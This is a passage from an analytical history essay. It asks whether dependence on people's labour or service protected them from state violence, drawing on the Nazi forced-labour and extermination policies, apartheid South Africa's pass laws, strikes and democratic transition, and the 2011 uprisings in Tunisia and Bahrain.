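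Some historians, including Isaiah Trunk, have argued that the occupation authorities set out to reduce the Jewish population in the ghettos. Browning replies that officials with this aim would not have pleaded for food or boasted of reducing the death rate. His evidence is convincing for the ghetto managers, but their superiors knew that people were starving and still gave everyone else priority for food. In October 1941 Frank's head of public health told a meeting of doctors that the Germans could either starve the Jews or shoot them, and they applauded.

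### Killing skilled workers

Early in 1942 the army began sending Soviet prisoners and Polish workers from the General Government to Germany, so officials in Warsaw came to see the ghetto as a labour reserve. The ghetto's registered exports rose from 3.7 million zloty in January to 15.1 million in the first three weeks of July. That month Himmler gave the definitive order to kill the Jews of the General Government. On 22 July the SS began deporting people from Warsaw to the extermination camp at Treblinka, and within two months it had sent more than 250,000 there.

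The army objected. In September its commander in the General Government, Curt von Gienanth, wrote that Jews made up 300,000 of the region's million or so industrial workers, 100,000 of them skilled, and asked the SS to wait until the army had trained replacements. He soon lost his post. Himmler agreed to keep some Jewish workers in camps under SS control, but wanted Poles to take over their jobs and wrote that these Jews too would have to disappear one day, as Hitler wished. His plan depended on Polish workers, whom Sauckel was already sending to Germany.

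In September 1942 Hitler approved the use of concentration camp prisoners in arms factories. Yet until 1943 the SS kept sending almost all the Jews in camps inside Germany to extermination camps, even though, as the Sydney Jewish Museum's *Forced Labour* notes, the economy urgently needed them.

On 3 and 4 November 1943, SS and police units shot about 42,000 Jews at Majdanek, Trawniki and Poniatowa, three camps in the Lublin district. Many of them worked for private textile firms or for an SS company, which had to close for lack of workers. Prisoners had recently revolted at the Treblinka and Sobibór extermination camps, and Himmler wanted to prevent more uprisings. The SS destroyed a source of its own income, which we would not expect from Olson's argument.

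### Selection for work in 1944

By 1944 the Red Army had retaken most of the Soviet territory where the Germans had been rounding up civilians for forced labour. That spring Hitler, after years of trying to remove every Jew from Germany, agreed to bring in 100,000 Hungarian Jews to build bombproof aircraft factories. Between May and July, Hungarian and German officials deported about 430,000 Jews from Hungary, nearly all of them to Auschwitz. SS doctors there chose roughly a quarter for work. The SS gassed the rest, including almost all the children, old people and mothers with small children.

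The change supports the idea that workers are safer when they are hard to replace, but the protection covered few people, often lasted only months and left families exposed. In Łódź, the Jewish leader Chaim Rumkowski had tried to protect the ghetto by making it indispensable. In September 1942 the Germans deported and murdered about 15,000 people from there, mainly children under ten, the old and the sick. Jewish leaders elsewhere tried to save their communities through work, but *The Development of Holocaust Research* concludes that this ultimately failed, like every other strategy they tried.

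### "Annihilation through labour"

Historians often use the phrase "annihilation through labour" for SS camps where prisoners worked until they died. The Nazis used it themselves in September 1942, when Himmler and the justice minister, Otto Thierack, agreed to hand certain convicts and all Jewish, Roma, Russian and Ukrainian prisoners in the justice system to the SS for that purpose. The minutes of the Wannsee Conference, where officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews in January 1942, describe a plan for road gangs in which many Jews would die and the SS would kill the survivors.

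Forced labour was also deadly before that plan. Welt am Sonntag (2023) applies the phrase to labour camps for Jews in 1940, and reports that 3,483 of 7,223 men deported from Radom had died by that autumn. Many camp workers dug an anti-tank ditch along the Soviet border, which was of no use to the German army when it invaded the Soviet Union the following year. Holocaust Denial on Trial treats selection, forced labour and extermination camps as parts of one system of planned murder.

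Other historians doubt that the phrase describes the whole camp system. Buggeln (2009), in *Building to Death*, stresses that conditions varied greatly between the subcamps that the SS built near arms factories and construction sites. Jens-Christian Wagner argues that the SS exploited some prisoners and systematically murdered others, especially Jews, with limited overlap between the two groups. The SS also tried to reduce deaths among prisoners it wanted to keep. In December 1942 it ordered camp commandants to lower the death rate, and by its own figures the monthly rate fell from about 10 per cent of prisoners that month to about 2 per cent the following August. These figures exclude people killed on arrival.

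The evidence suggests that working people to death was a deliberate policy for Jews and some convicts, and that many other prisoners were worked to death because of hunger, brutality and the ease of replacing them. A company paid the SS a daily fee for each prisoner and lost nothing when one died, much like employers who leased convicts in the American South. But companies did not always profit. Hayes cites research showing that slave labourers did only about 15 per cent of the construction work at the chemical company IG Farben's plant near Auschwitz. He thinks the company took them partly to show the government it was doing all it could to meet its production targets.

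### Economic explanations and their critics

Some historians think economic calculation helped cause the murder of Europe's Jews. Götz Aly wrote about a "planning intelligentsia" in an essay reprinted in *The Holocaust*, edited by Omer Bartov. He and Susanne Heim argued that young economists and population experts saw Poland as overcrowded and poor, and saw removing its Jews as a way to modernise it. On this account, the planners thought that Jews, whatever work they did, took up food, housing and jobs that others could use.

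The best evidence for the economic explanation concerns food. In August 1942 Germany demanded more grain from the General Government, and Frank's administration decided to feed only 300,000 Jews who worked for German interests and to let the other 1.2 million starve. Gerlach, in *The Extermination of the European Jews*, emphasises that the violence had several groups of victims and several motives. The need to save food can help explain why the killing sped up in 1942, but not why Germany deported Jews from countries where they did not draw on Poland's food supply.

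Browning also objects that the ghettos were not an economic dead end when the killing began. Frank's economists had made Warsaw's ghetto more productive, and the SS destroyed it just as the economists' plan began to work. Herbert (1993), in *Labour and extermination*, likewise gives Nazi ideology priority over economic interest. The planners Aly describes may have made murder seem reasonable to other officials, but they did not control whether the SS carried it out.

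### Why need protected some prisoners and not others

Soviet prisoners of war allow a comparison of how the same captors treated Jews and non-Jews. The army and the SS searched the camps for Jewish soldiers and killed about 50,000 of them, although Jewish prisoners could do the same work as Russian ones. The difference came from Nazi racial ideology. The Nazis despised Russians but were willing to use them as slaves, whereas they saw every Jew, including children, as an enemy.

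It also mattered who controlled the workers. The army kept custody of most Soviet prisoners, and once the war went badly, army officers and labour officials could argue for their rations with some success. The SS controlled most Jewish workers in the General Government after the summer of 1942, so generals and factory owners had to ask Himmler for them. While the army expected a quick victory, it lost nothing when prisoners died, and in this it resembled Trotha's force in South West Africa. Later it had to fight a long war and needed weapons that those prisoners could have helped to make.

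Łódź lay in territory that Germany had annexed, outside the General Government, and Greiser's administration earned money from its ghetto. The ghetto survived longer than any other large ghetto in Poland, with almost all its remaining inhabitants at work. In August 1944 the Germans deported nearly 70,000 of them, most to Auschwitz, where the SS murdered the majority on arrival.

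## Black labour under apartheid

Unlike the workers of the Łódź ghetto, Black workers in South Africa were eventually able to use their economic importance against the authorities. White people made up less than a fifth of the country's population in 1960, and they relied on Black labour in the gold mines, on farms and in factories. White voters elected the National Party in 1948, and it built the system known as apartheid. Its laws classified everyone as white, African, Indian or Coloured (of mixed descent) and kept national power for whites. Opponents of the system used "black" for African, Indian and Coloured people alike.

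### Passes and compounds

South Africa's gold lay deep underground in poor ore and governments fixed its price, so mine owners kept wages low to make a profit. The economic historian Charles Feinstein thought the industry would probably not have survived the early twentieth century if it had paid Black workers better, according to *The collapse of a contradiction*, a review of his work in *Times Higher Education*.

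The mines recruited men on contracts from neighbouring territories and from the reserves, the small part of the country where Africans could hold land. The men lived in compounds, guarded barracks beside the mine, and the company could lock the gates if they refused to work. Their families stayed behind and grew some of their own food, so the company could pay less than a family needed to live on.

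Factories and farms relied more on the pass laws. An African needed an approved pass to live or look for work in a white area, and state labour bureaux controlled who could take a job there. Greenberg's *State against the market in South Africa* quotes officials who presented the bureaux as a help to men who would otherwise spend days wandering about looking for work. But a worker dismissed for slacking or joining a union could lose his pass and have to leave the city. This left him with worse alternatives to his job, which in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model lets an employer pay less. Leaving a bad employer, which had given Black workers in the American South some protection, could be a crime in South Africa.

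Cultural Survival, an indigenous rights organisation, reported 12 million pass-law arrests since 1948. Pass-law offenders made up about a third of the country's prisoners.

### "Superfluous" people

White cities needed African workers, but the government did not want Africans to settle there. African witnesses had complained of this to a government commission of 1930–32, long before apartheid. In a passage that D. C. Hindson quotes, they compared themselves to horses in a stable and said that white people wanted their labour and then wanted them "removed so far away from you" until their labour was needed again.

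From 1952 an African could usually gain the right to live in a city only by being born there and staying, working for one employer for ten years, or living there legally for fifteen. In a 1967 circular to officials, the government described Africans as temporary residents of white areas who could stay while they offered their labour. It told officials to resettle the old, the unfit, widows and women with dependent children.

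In 1967 the politician G. F. van L. Froneman told Parliament that labour was the neighbouring states' "major export commodity" (Hansard, *House of Assembly*, 1967). He is better known for describing workers' wives, children and other dependants as "superfluous appendages".

The government sent these people to the homelands, the former reserves, which it planned to turn into separate African states. The Surplus People Project, a group of researchers and activists, counted the people the government moved between 1960 and 1982. Haysom (1984) gives the main categories.

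| Reason for removal | People moved |
|---|---|
| Eviction from white-owned farms | 1,129,000 |
| Clearing African-owned land in white areas, and redrawing homeland borders | 614,000 |
| Moving urban Africans | 730,000 |
| Group Areas Act, which gave each race its own districts | 834,000 |

Smaller categories of removal bring the total to more than 3.5 million people. The government admitted moving almost two million, according to South African History Online's *South Africa concedes that almost two million Black people have been relocated* (2012).

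The farm evictions are the best evidence that people became less safe when elites no longer needed them. White farmers were buying tractors and combine harvesters, and the government helped them evict African tenants who had worked part of the year in return for land. But many other removals affected people whose work employers still wanted. The Group Areas Act mainly uprooted Coloured and Indian townspeople, who kept working in the same cities. In the Transvaal, the province around Johannesburg, the government moved some whole townships to the nearest homeland, and residents commuted from there, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report*.

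A man's job could protect him from removal without protecting his family. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses after apartheid ended, described communities "dumped" in homelands without work. The homelands' population grew by 57 per cent between 1960 and 1970, though their land already could not feed the people living there.

The government also tried to reduce its dependence on urban African labour. A 1967 law let it stop city factories from hiring more African workers, and the government subsidised firms that moved to the edges of the homelands. Even so, city employers kept needing more workers.

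### From the mine strike of 1946 to Durban

On 12 August 1946, before apartheid began, about 76,000 black miners near Johannesburg went on strike for 10 shillings a day. They slept on concrete beds and wanted the mine owners to recognise their union, according to South African History Online's *African mine workers strike 1946*. Police crushed the strike within a week. Officially they killed nine miners and wounded 1,248, but South African History Online's *1946 African mineworkers strike* treats the death toll as too low. EBSCO's *South African Black Workers Strike* puts the dead at twelve or more and says that police forced the strikers back at gunpoint.

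Gold was the country's main export, so the state depended heavily on Black miners. That gave it a reason to end their strike quickly, and the compounds where they lived made this easy. Their union collapsed. Black miners' real wages were no higher at the end of the 1960s than in 1911, because the mines could recruit across southern Africa.

That supply became less reliable in 1974, when Malawi stopped sending miners after a plane crash killed dozens of them. Mozambique, another large supplier, became independent the next year and sent far fewer men. The mines raised wages steeply to attract South Africans. The shortage of recruits was only part of the reason, since the gold price had also risen greatly and the owners could afford to pay more.

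By then, factory workers had shown that they could strike without a legal union. Early in 1973 nearly 100,000 workers stopped work in and around Durban, a port city with many textile factories. They refused to elect representatives, whom employers could have dismissed or police arrested. The police mostly held back, and many employers granted small pay rises. Unlike the miners, these workers lived in townships spread around the city, which made them hard to surround. Many also had experience that made them costly to replace.

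### Legal unions and the strike of 1987

In 1979 the government legalised Black trade unions. It hoped to supervise unions that were already growing, but their members used the new rights to organise more strikes. Reform also suited employers who wanted a settled, skilled workforce. Manufacturers needed better-trained workers than the mines did, and Feinstein thought a system built on cheap, unskilled labour had become a burden on them.

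In August 1987 the National Union of Mineworkers, founded in 1982, led a three-week strike that was the largest test of the new unions. Estimates of the number of strikers range from 250,000 to 350,000. Gold provided almost half the country's foreign earnings, but with millions of people out of work, mining companies could find replacements. The mine owners, led by Anglo American, the biggest company, dismissed about 50,000 strikers, and at least nine miners died in the violence. The union accepted roughly the pay offer it had rejected, although the companies later took back many of the dismissed men.

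Mine owners needed armed police to defeat the 1946 strike, but in 1987 unemployment was much of the reason they won. The 1987 strike still cost them a great deal of output, and the union and the other sources of unrest remained.

### Why business leaders began to want democracy

In *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000), the political scientist Elisabeth Wood argues that such costs brought about South Africa's transition to democracy. She compares South Africa with El Salvador, where peasants and guerrillas fought a civil war against landlords and the army. She calls both countries oligarchic societies, in which economic elites earn more than they would in a free labour market because the state coerces workers for them. These elites oppose democracy partly because voters would abolish the coercion.

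Wood distinguishes economic elites, who own the mines and factories, from regime elites, who hold office. The South African state could contain the revolt by force but could not end it, and strikes, boycotts, sabotage and sanctions kept reducing profits. As a result, a large share of the owners came to prefer a compromise and pressed the government to negotiate. The unrest also produced leaders whom the government had to include in any settlement.

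Workers and owners could make a deal because they needed each other economically. Workers would gain the vote and accept a market economy, while owners would give up coerced labour and get constitutional protection for their property. According to Webster and Adler's *Towards a Class Compromise in South Africa's "Double Transition"*, the conventional wisdom on both the left and the right is that the deal left the economic pillars of apartheid intact.

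An invented example shows why the unrest had to last. Suppose business earns 100 a year under apartheid in quiet times and 70 during unrest, and that it values each year's profit at nine-tenths of the previous year's. Democracy would bring 80 a year for ever, worth 800 today, because wages and taxes would rise. If the constitution protected property, democracy would bring 90 a year, worth 900 today.

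| How long owners expect unrest to last | Value of keeping apartheid |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 970 |
| 5 years | 877 |
| 15 years | 762 |
| For ever | 700 |

Owners without guarantees should accept democracy only if they expect more than ten years of unrest, but with guarantees they should prefer it if they expect about four. On this reasoning, a brief revolt that police can crush changes little, however many people take part.

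### Unrest and investment

Wood interviewed people on both sides and statistically analysed the economy, particularly investment. If she is right, owners should have invested less as unrest grew, even where profits had not yet fallen. Heintz (2000), in *Distribution, investment, and employment in South Africa*, tested this using 1970–1993 data from seven sectors, including mining and manufacturing.

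He built a yearly index of unrest from the numbers of strikes, people detained without trial and prisoners. He then estimated how unrest affected the growth of each sector's buildings and machinery, after allowing for profits, output growth and the cost of capital. Between 1970–75 and 1985–92, rising unrest reduced that growth by an estimated 4.59 percentage points a year. Lower profits reduced it by another 2.29 points, and slower output growth by 1.81. The cost of capital had no clear effect.

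The result supports Wood, but it does not isolate the power of workers. The index has the same value for every sector in a given year, so sanctions, the loss of foreign loans, or anything else that harmed the whole country while unrest was rising could inflate the estimate. The index also counts the state's own repression as unrest, and more detentions might have frightened investors even without strikes. Investment first dropped sharply in the mid-1970s, after the Durban strikes but also during a world recession.

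*Capital Accumulation and Macro Policy in South Africa* attributes most of the fall in investment to political instability, independent of profits. In *Human rights, political instability and investment in South Africa*, Fielding (2001) found that political conditions explained some of the changes in investment over time, but adding them to his earlier economic model did not overturn it. *The Political Economy of Institutions* (2022) treats instability as part of a wider problem with the country's institutions. Unrest probably discouraged investment, but its exact share of the decline is uncertain.

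### Sanctions, debt and the Cold War

Foreign pressure also raised the cost of apartheid. In 1985 American banks refused to renew short-term loans, and the government suspended repayments on much of its foreign debt. The United States and European countries tightened sanctions over the next year. This pressure is only partly a rival to Wood's explanation, because the banks and foreign governments were reacting largely to the township revolt and its repression. But a country that borrowed less abroad, or had more powerful allies, might have withstood the same revolt for longer.

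The end of the Cold War reduced the risks of democracy for white South Africans. The African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, had relied on Soviet support and was allied with the Communist Party. When Soviet power collapsed, whites had less reason to fear that an ANC government would seize their property. President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC in February 1990, three months after the Berlin Wall opened, and the Soviet collapse probably influenced his timing. It cannot explain why business leaders changed their minds, because Anglo American's chairman, Gavin Relly, had already led a group of them to meet the ANC in Zambia in September 1985. Wanting democracy did not stop his company from fighting a union, and it carried out most of the dismissals in the 1987 miners' strike.

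Two economic explanations give workers' protests a smaller role. Lowenberg (1997), in *Why South Africa's Apartheid Economy Failed*, blames apartheid's inefficiency, which became more costly as manufacturing grew. Poor schooling left employers short of skilled workers, and the country came to rely too much on foreign capital. *Political transition in a small open economy* (2014) argues that owners feared democracy less once they could move money abroad, because a democratic government would have to limit taxes to keep capital in the country. Both explanations help to explain why owners accepted a settlement, but they explain less well why the government's main concessions to Black workers and the ANC followed waves of unrest.

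The township revolt is harder to fit into an argument about labour, because many participants were pupils or unemployed. From 1984 they refused to pay rent, boycotted white-owned shops and made some townships impossible to govern. People whom employers did not need could therefore also raise the cost of apartheid, much as the Niger Delta's militants could stop the flow of oil. Wood counts unemployed people among the insurgents. Strikers were especially powerful because they could stop output directly, but the business leaders who went to Zambia did so during the township revolt, two years before the great mine strike.

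### Killings that dependence did not prevent

On 21 March 1960 police at Sharpeville, a township south of Johannesburg, fired on a crowd protesting against the pass laws and killed 69 people. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission stressed that the dead were not armed guerrillas. Investors pulled money out of the country, and business organisations urged the government to relax the pass laws. The prime minister, Hendrik Verwoerd, refused, and banned the ANC and a rival movement. The protests died down, and the economy grew fast for the rest of the decade. Businesses still needed Black workers, but once the unrest had stopped they had little reason to demand more than minor changes.

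In June 1976 police shot schoolchildren in Soweto, Johannesburg's largest group of townships, who were protesting against lessons in Afrikaans. An official inquiry counted 575 deaths as the revolt spread across the country, most of them caused by police. Between 2,000 and 3,000 people died in the uprising of the mid-1980s, some of them killed by protesters who attacked suspected informers. In 1986 the government declared a national emergency and arrested tens of thousands of activists. It abolished the pass laws the same year, easing its control over workers' movements while repressing their political organisations more harshly.

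The police lost nothing when they shot a protester, and employers lost at most a few workers. The schoolchildren who protested in Soweto were not yet working. The army relied mainly on white conscripts, so the state did not need most Black men to serve willingly.

Even so, the South African government never tried to exterminate the black population. Wright argued that it needed black workers, which is plausible because whites could not have run the mines, farms and factories alone. But the government may also have held back because it could push unwanted people into the homelands, or because foreign governments were watching. No comparison within South Africa shows how much each of these reasons mattered.

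Political violence killed about 20,000 people in the decade from 1985, most of them after 1990, during the negotiations to end apartheid. In those years, supporters of the ANC fought those of Inkatha, a Zulu nationalist movement, and parts of the security forces secretly trained and armed Inkatha's men. Employers needed workers as much as before, but the struggle over who would rule had become more urgent.

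In April 1994 South Africans of every race voted together for the first time, and the ANC won. Governments since then have raised Africans' state pensions to the level white pensioners had enjoyed (Cox 2025, *South Africa in History's Shadow*). Few employers need these pensioners' labour, but the pensioners can vote. In August 2012 police shot dead 34 striking miners at the Marikana platinum mine, although the miners had both votes and economic importance.

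## Tunisia and Bahrain in 2011

Unions called large strikes in both Tunisia and Bahrain. In Tunisia, protests that began in December 2010 drove out President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali within a month. In Bahrain, where protests began in February 2011, King Hamad bin Isa Al Khalifa crushed them with partly foreign forces and help from neighbouring monarchies. A ruler who recruits from the people he represses takes a greater risk than apartheid governments did in sending white conscripts against Black protesters, because his men may refuse to shoot their neighbours.

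### Police killings and strikes in Tunisia

On 17 December 2010 Mohamed Bouazizi, a street vendor in the inland town of Sidi Bouzid, set himself on fire after police confiscated his scales. Protests over jobs, corruption and police abuse spread through the poor towns of the interior, and Ben Ali sent in the police and National Guard. Human Rights Watch (2011) describes a demonstration in Tala on 8 January, where police used tear gas and their commander told the crowd to disperse. When people stayed, he ordered his men to fire, and they killed Ahmed Ben Ammar Boulâabi, a 32-year-old day labourer. A Tunisian commission later counted 338 deaths in the revolution, including prisoners who died in jail and people killed after Ben Ali left power.

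The Tunisian General Labour Union was the country's only large union federation. Its national leaders had long cooperated with the government and at first tried to mediate, but teachers and other local members joined the protests early. As the killings continued, the leadership allowed regional branches to call general strikes. The strike in Sfax, the second-largest city, brought out tens of thousands of people on 12 January. The strike in Tunis on 14 January lasted two hours.

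Strikes this short reduced output and tax revenue very little. They hurt Ben Ali mainly by putting large crowds on the streets of the main cities, where the police were already overwhelmed and running out of tear gas.

### The order that nobody gave

According to a popular account, Ben Ali ordered the army to fire on the crowds, but its chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, refused, and Ben Ali had to flee. In *Actions of the Tunisian Army in Gafsa in 2008*, Signé and Smida treat the refusal as fact and date it to 12 January. Daily News Egypt's *Tunisian army emerges strong from people's revolt* quotes a former French ambassador, Admiral Jacques Lanxade, who believed Ben Ali had fired Ammar for refusing.

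Ammar told a military court in April 2011 that he had received no instructions to shoot, according to Grewal's *How Disinformation Fueled the Tunisian Revolution* in New Lines Magazine. Ammar had little reason to lie, since the story of his refusal had made him a national hero. Ben Ali had not fired him either, because on 14 January he put Ammar in charge of the Interior Ministry's operations room. Yassine Ayari, a blogger whose father was an army colonel, later wrote that he had invented the refusal in order to unsettle the government.

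The army's actual conduct was more ambiguous. Ben Ali feared a coup, so he had kept the army small. By Daily News Egypt's figures, it had about 35,000 men, against some 100,000 police. On 8 January he sent troops to guard police stations and ruling-party offices in two inland towns, and the next day across the country. Ammar obeyed, which freed the police to confront the protesters. But when crowds attacked these buildings, the soldiers usually did not intervene, and a few tried to protect protesters from the police. Many of the soldiers were conscripts with no training in repression.

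The rumour made people less afraid to protest and led many police officers to doubt that the army would support them. On the evening of 13 January, some officers handed in their weapons at army barracks. The next afternoon Samir Tarhouni, head of the police anti-terrorism brigade, went to Tunis airport with eleven men and seized 28 of the president's in-laws as they tried to leave. Two other commanders joined him, and his group grew to 170. The head of the presidential guard told Ben Ali that he could no longer guarantee the president's safety, and Ben Ali flew to Saudi Arabia that evening.

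The men who mutinied belonged to the forces Ben Ali had favoured, and they acted partly because they expected others to abandon him. Guards like those of Hume's emperor have to judge both their ruler and what the other guards will do. One retired Tunisian general told Grewal that Ben Ali and Ammar knew soldiers would not have obeyed an order to fire. If the general was right, Ben Ali's need for willing soldiers restrained him before anyone had to refuse.

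The army was less restrained than its reputation suggests. *Remembering January 2011 with Light on Tunisia Army Abuses* reports that soldiers with little experience of keeping order made many "tragic mistakes" during the curfew. Ammar later faced a homicide charge, according to Justice Info's *Tunisia*.

### Protest and foreign troops in Bahrain

Bahrain is an island kingdom that had about 1.2 million inhabitants in 2011, fewer than half of them citizens. Most citizens are Shia Muslims, but the royal family is Sunni, and Sunnis hold most senior posts in the armed forces. From 14 February, protesters gathered at a roundabout in the capital, Manama, to demand an elected government and fairer access to jobs and housing. The *Report of the Bahrain Independent Commission of Inquiry* (Bassiouni, Rodley and colleagues, 2011), which the king commissioned, gives the fullest account of what followed.

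Security forces killed seven people in the first week. On 19 February the crown prince reopened the roundabout to protesters, and nobody died in the unrest for more than three weeks. Teachers went on strike from 20 February. The General Federation of Bahrain Trade Unions called a general strike but suspended it on 21 February because the security forces had withdrawn. The largest marches drew an estimated 100,000 people or more.

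Talks between the crown prince and the opposition made little progress, and clashes increased. On 13 March the federation called another general strike, to begin the next day. Saudi troops arrived on 14 March at the king's request, about 1,200 of them according to Amnesty International (2012). Units from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar followed, bringing the joint force to about 5,000. The king declared a state of emergency on 15 March, and his forces cleared the roundabout the next day.

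Bassiouni and colleagues linked 35 deaths between 14 February and 15 April to the unrest.

| People who died | Number | Whom the commission held responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed by security forces | 13 | Interior Ministry 10, army 2, unidentified force 1 |
| Civilians whose deaths it attributed to torture | 5 | Four had been in Interior Ministry custody, one in that of the National Security Agency |
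| Other civilians | 8 | Not established |
| Foreign workers | 4 | Civilians 2, army 1, not established 1 |
| Police and soldiers | 5 | Demonstrators 3, army 1, not established 1 |

The Interior Ministry recorded 1,950 arrests. The commission described masked men breaking into homes at night. It received 559 complaints of mistreatment in custody, all but nine from Shia.

The Bahrain Independent Commission of Inquiry found no evidence that the Gulf troops had committed abuses. Their job was to guard important sites and prepare for an attack from abroad, and they took over bases that Bahraini units had left to deploy in the field. Ben Ali's army had likewise guarded buildings so that the police could confront the crowds, but his soldiers were often from the same poor regions as the protesters. Saudi and Emirati soldiers had no relatives in Manama's crowds and answered to their own governments.

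Bahrain's own forces were partly foreign too. The army employed about 12,000 people, and the commission estimated that a large number came from Iraq, Jordan, Syria, Pakistan and Yemen. In the weeks around the crackdown, advertisements appeared in Pakistan for former soldiers and riot instructors to join Bahrain's National Guard. A foreign recruit who refuses an order can lose his right to live in the country as well as his pay, and he is less likely to know the people he is facing.

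Some Bahrainis in uniform did refuse. The commission learned that the government had arrested 110 Interior Ministry employees for staying away from work or disobeying orders. Many of them complained of insults to their sect. One officer received a three-year prison sentence and lost his job. But few enough refused that the government could punish them and continue its crackdown.

### Replacing the strikers

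The union federation called off its strike on 22 March after senior officials assured it that nobody would be punished for taking part. Employers then dismissed about 2,460 private-sector workers and around 2,000 public employees, though the report's totals differ slightly between chapters. Together they equalled about one in seventeen of the Bahraini workers the commission counted. The dismissed workers included 57 of the 216 union leaders.

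Many employers dismissed people for being absent without asking why they had missed work. The airline Gulf Air admitted that it had assumed its missing staff were at the protests. Some employers admitted that they had not dismissed Sunni employees who had also been absent.

Replacing these workers was easier than it would have been in Tunisia, where citizens did nearly all the work. Foreigners made up 83 per cent of Bahrain's workforce, about 375,000 of 452,000 people, so even a strike by every Bahraini would have involved only about one worker in six. Migrants generally accepted lower pay and worse conditions than citizens and, as elsewhere in the Gulf, risked deportation if they went on strike. The partly state-owned telecommunications company Batelco dismissed 172 people and had hired 96 replacements by August.

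Competition for jobs also made it harder for strikers to win the migrants' support. Many poorer Bahrainis thought foreign workers took too much of the country's wealth. Protesters attacked some of these workers, partly because they assumed Sunni foreigners belonged to the security forces. Amnesty International reports that one such attack on 13 March killed two Asian workers.

But many of the dismissed workers were hard to replace. When the Bahrain Chamber of Commerce surveyed firms about the effects of losing employees, 45 per cent reported a partial halt in business and another 22 per cent a complete one. Hundreds of firms were asking for help at the time, so they may have exaggerated. Still, two-thirds is a large share, and the dismissals make more sense as punishment than as a way to save money. Gulf Air told the commission that it had stopped reinstating at least eight people on orders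 from the National Security Agency. The government wanted to break the opposition, and employers bore much of the cost.

Oil income helped the government absorb the rest. Nine in ten firms in the survey had received government support for their losses. Bahrain had little oil by Gulf standards, and more than four-fifths of its crude came from an offshore field shared with Saudi Arabia. But petroleum made up 79 per cent of its exports, and citizens paid no income tax. In March 2011 the Gulf monarchies also promised Bahrain $10 billion in aid. The king therefore needed his citizens' taxes less than the size of his own oilfields would suggest.

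In August he ordered employers to work towards reinstating the people they had dismissed. By November, 1,682 public employees and 820 private workers had their jobs back. He may have wanted experienced staff back, but foreign pressure may also have influenced him. American unions had complained that the dismissals broke a trade agreement between the United States and Bahrain.

### When soldiers refuse orders

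Zoltan Barany compared how the armies of six Arab countries responded to the uprisings of 2011. The armies of Tunisia and Egypt abandoned their presidents, those of Libya and Yemen split, and those of Syria and Bahrain stayed loyal. He explained the differences largely by how rulers had treated their soldiers and whether the soldiers identified with the protesters. Eva Bellin similarly argued that an army is more willing to shoot protesters if family, sect or money ties its officers to the ruler. In her account, an army that is an institution independent of the ruler can expect to outlast him, and shooting large peaceful crowds would damage its discipline and reputation. Both accounts fit the cases well, but this is weak evidence because Barany and Bellin developed them partly from those few cases.

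BTI Blog's *Militaries Hold the Key to Power in a Dictator's Endgame* describes a larger study of peaceful mass protests against dictators between 1946 and 2014 in which the dictator's survival depended on the army. The researchers classified armies by whether they attacked the protesters, stayed in barracks, joined the opposition or staged a coup. They classified Tunisia's army as joining the opposition, which overstates what its commanders did.

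Albrecht and Ohl avoid this problem in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty* (2016) by treating commanders and ordinary soldiers separately. They interviewed more than 100 soldiers and witnesses from Bahrain, Yemen and Syria. They explain in The Washington Post's *Why some (but not all) Middle East militaries stand by their leaders* that commanders usually obey when an uprising begins, because disobeying would mean giving up a secure position for an uncertain one. Ordinary soldiers have less to lose from a change of ruler, and they do the shooting and risk being shot. They mostly obey if their superiors can watch and punish them.

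In Yemen, General Ali Mohsen joined the uprising, and his troops followed him because he paid their salaries directly. In Bahrain, members of the ruling family held top commands, and officers in such a small country could easily detect disobedience. Albrecht and Ohl think this explains the army's loyalty better than sect does. The 110 arrests at the Interior Ministry support their point about punishment, but they also fit the sectarian explanation, since Shia staff seem to have been more likely to disobey.

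### Mass protest and oil

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede between 1900 and 2006. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, and violent ones 26 per cent. They attribute much of the difference to the size of the campaigns, because the average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants and the average violent one about 50,000. Soldiers and officials are more likely to have friends and relatives in a larger crowd, and may then change sides. Campaigners also choose peaceful methods more often where they expect to win, which could explain part of the gap.

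Chenoweth later calculated that no campaign in these data had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Bahrain's campaign passed that threshold and still failed, as Chenoweth has acknowledged. A march of 100,000 would have been about 8 per cent of residents and almost a fifth of citizens. Large crowds are supposed to win over the people a ruler relies on, but Bahrain's king relied heavily on people from other countries.

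Oil may also have helped Bahrain's ruler. In *Mass protests and the resource curse*, Girod, Stewart and Walters (2018) argue that oil-rich dictators can put down protests by force because they can better withstand criticism at home and abroad. They use this to explain why repression ended the protests in Bahrain but provoked a backlash in Egypt and Tunisia.

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether oil prevents protest. *Buying Quiescence* used data on 153 autocracies from 1971 to 2016 and found no link between reliance on resource income and mass mobilisation for democracy. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) found that low levels of oil and gas revenue made nonviolent campaigns more likely and high levels made them less likely. These opposite effects could cancel out in an average, which may be why *Buying Quiescence* found no link. Neither result contradicts Girod and colleagues,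 since oil might do little to prevent protest but still help a ruler survive it.

### Sect, size and allies

Bahrain and Tunisia also differed in ways unrelated to labour that could explain the outcomes. Nearly all Tunisians are Sunni Muslims, and the protests drew people from every region and class. In Bahrain, many Sunnis feared what a Shia majority would do with power, and large crowds of them rallied for the king. The government blamed Iran for the unrest, though the commission found no evidence that established a link. Sunni support might have kept the king in power even without foreign recruits.

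The rates of killing were similar. Bahraini security forces killed 13 civilians, and five more deaths were attributed to torture, which together come to about 32 per million citizens. Tunisia's 338 deaths also come to about 32 per million, although that count covers a longer period and includes some deaths the state did not cause. Bahrain's rulers had less reason to fear that their forces would refuse to shoot, but they do not seem to have killed more freely. Their forces' loyalty mattered more afterwards, because the government survived and could arrest its opponents and dismiss them from their jobs.

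Foreign allies may have mattered most. A 25-kilometre causeway connects Bahrain to the Saudi province where most of the kingdom's Shia minority lives, so the Saudi royal family had strong reasons to keep a fellow monarch in power. The United States, which had a naval headquarters in Bahrain, largely limited itself to criticism. No country sent troops to save Ben Ali, though France's foreign minister offered French police expertise three days before he fled.

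Syria is a longer test of how far foreign fighters can replace a ruler's own. President Bashar al-Assad kept most of his senior officers after 2011, but many ordinary soldiers deserted. He stayed in power with the help of Iran, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and Russian aircraft, while the war killed hundreds of thousands of people. When rebels attacked in late 2024, his allies were weakened or busy with other wars. Few of his own soldiers would fight, and his government fell in less than two weeks.

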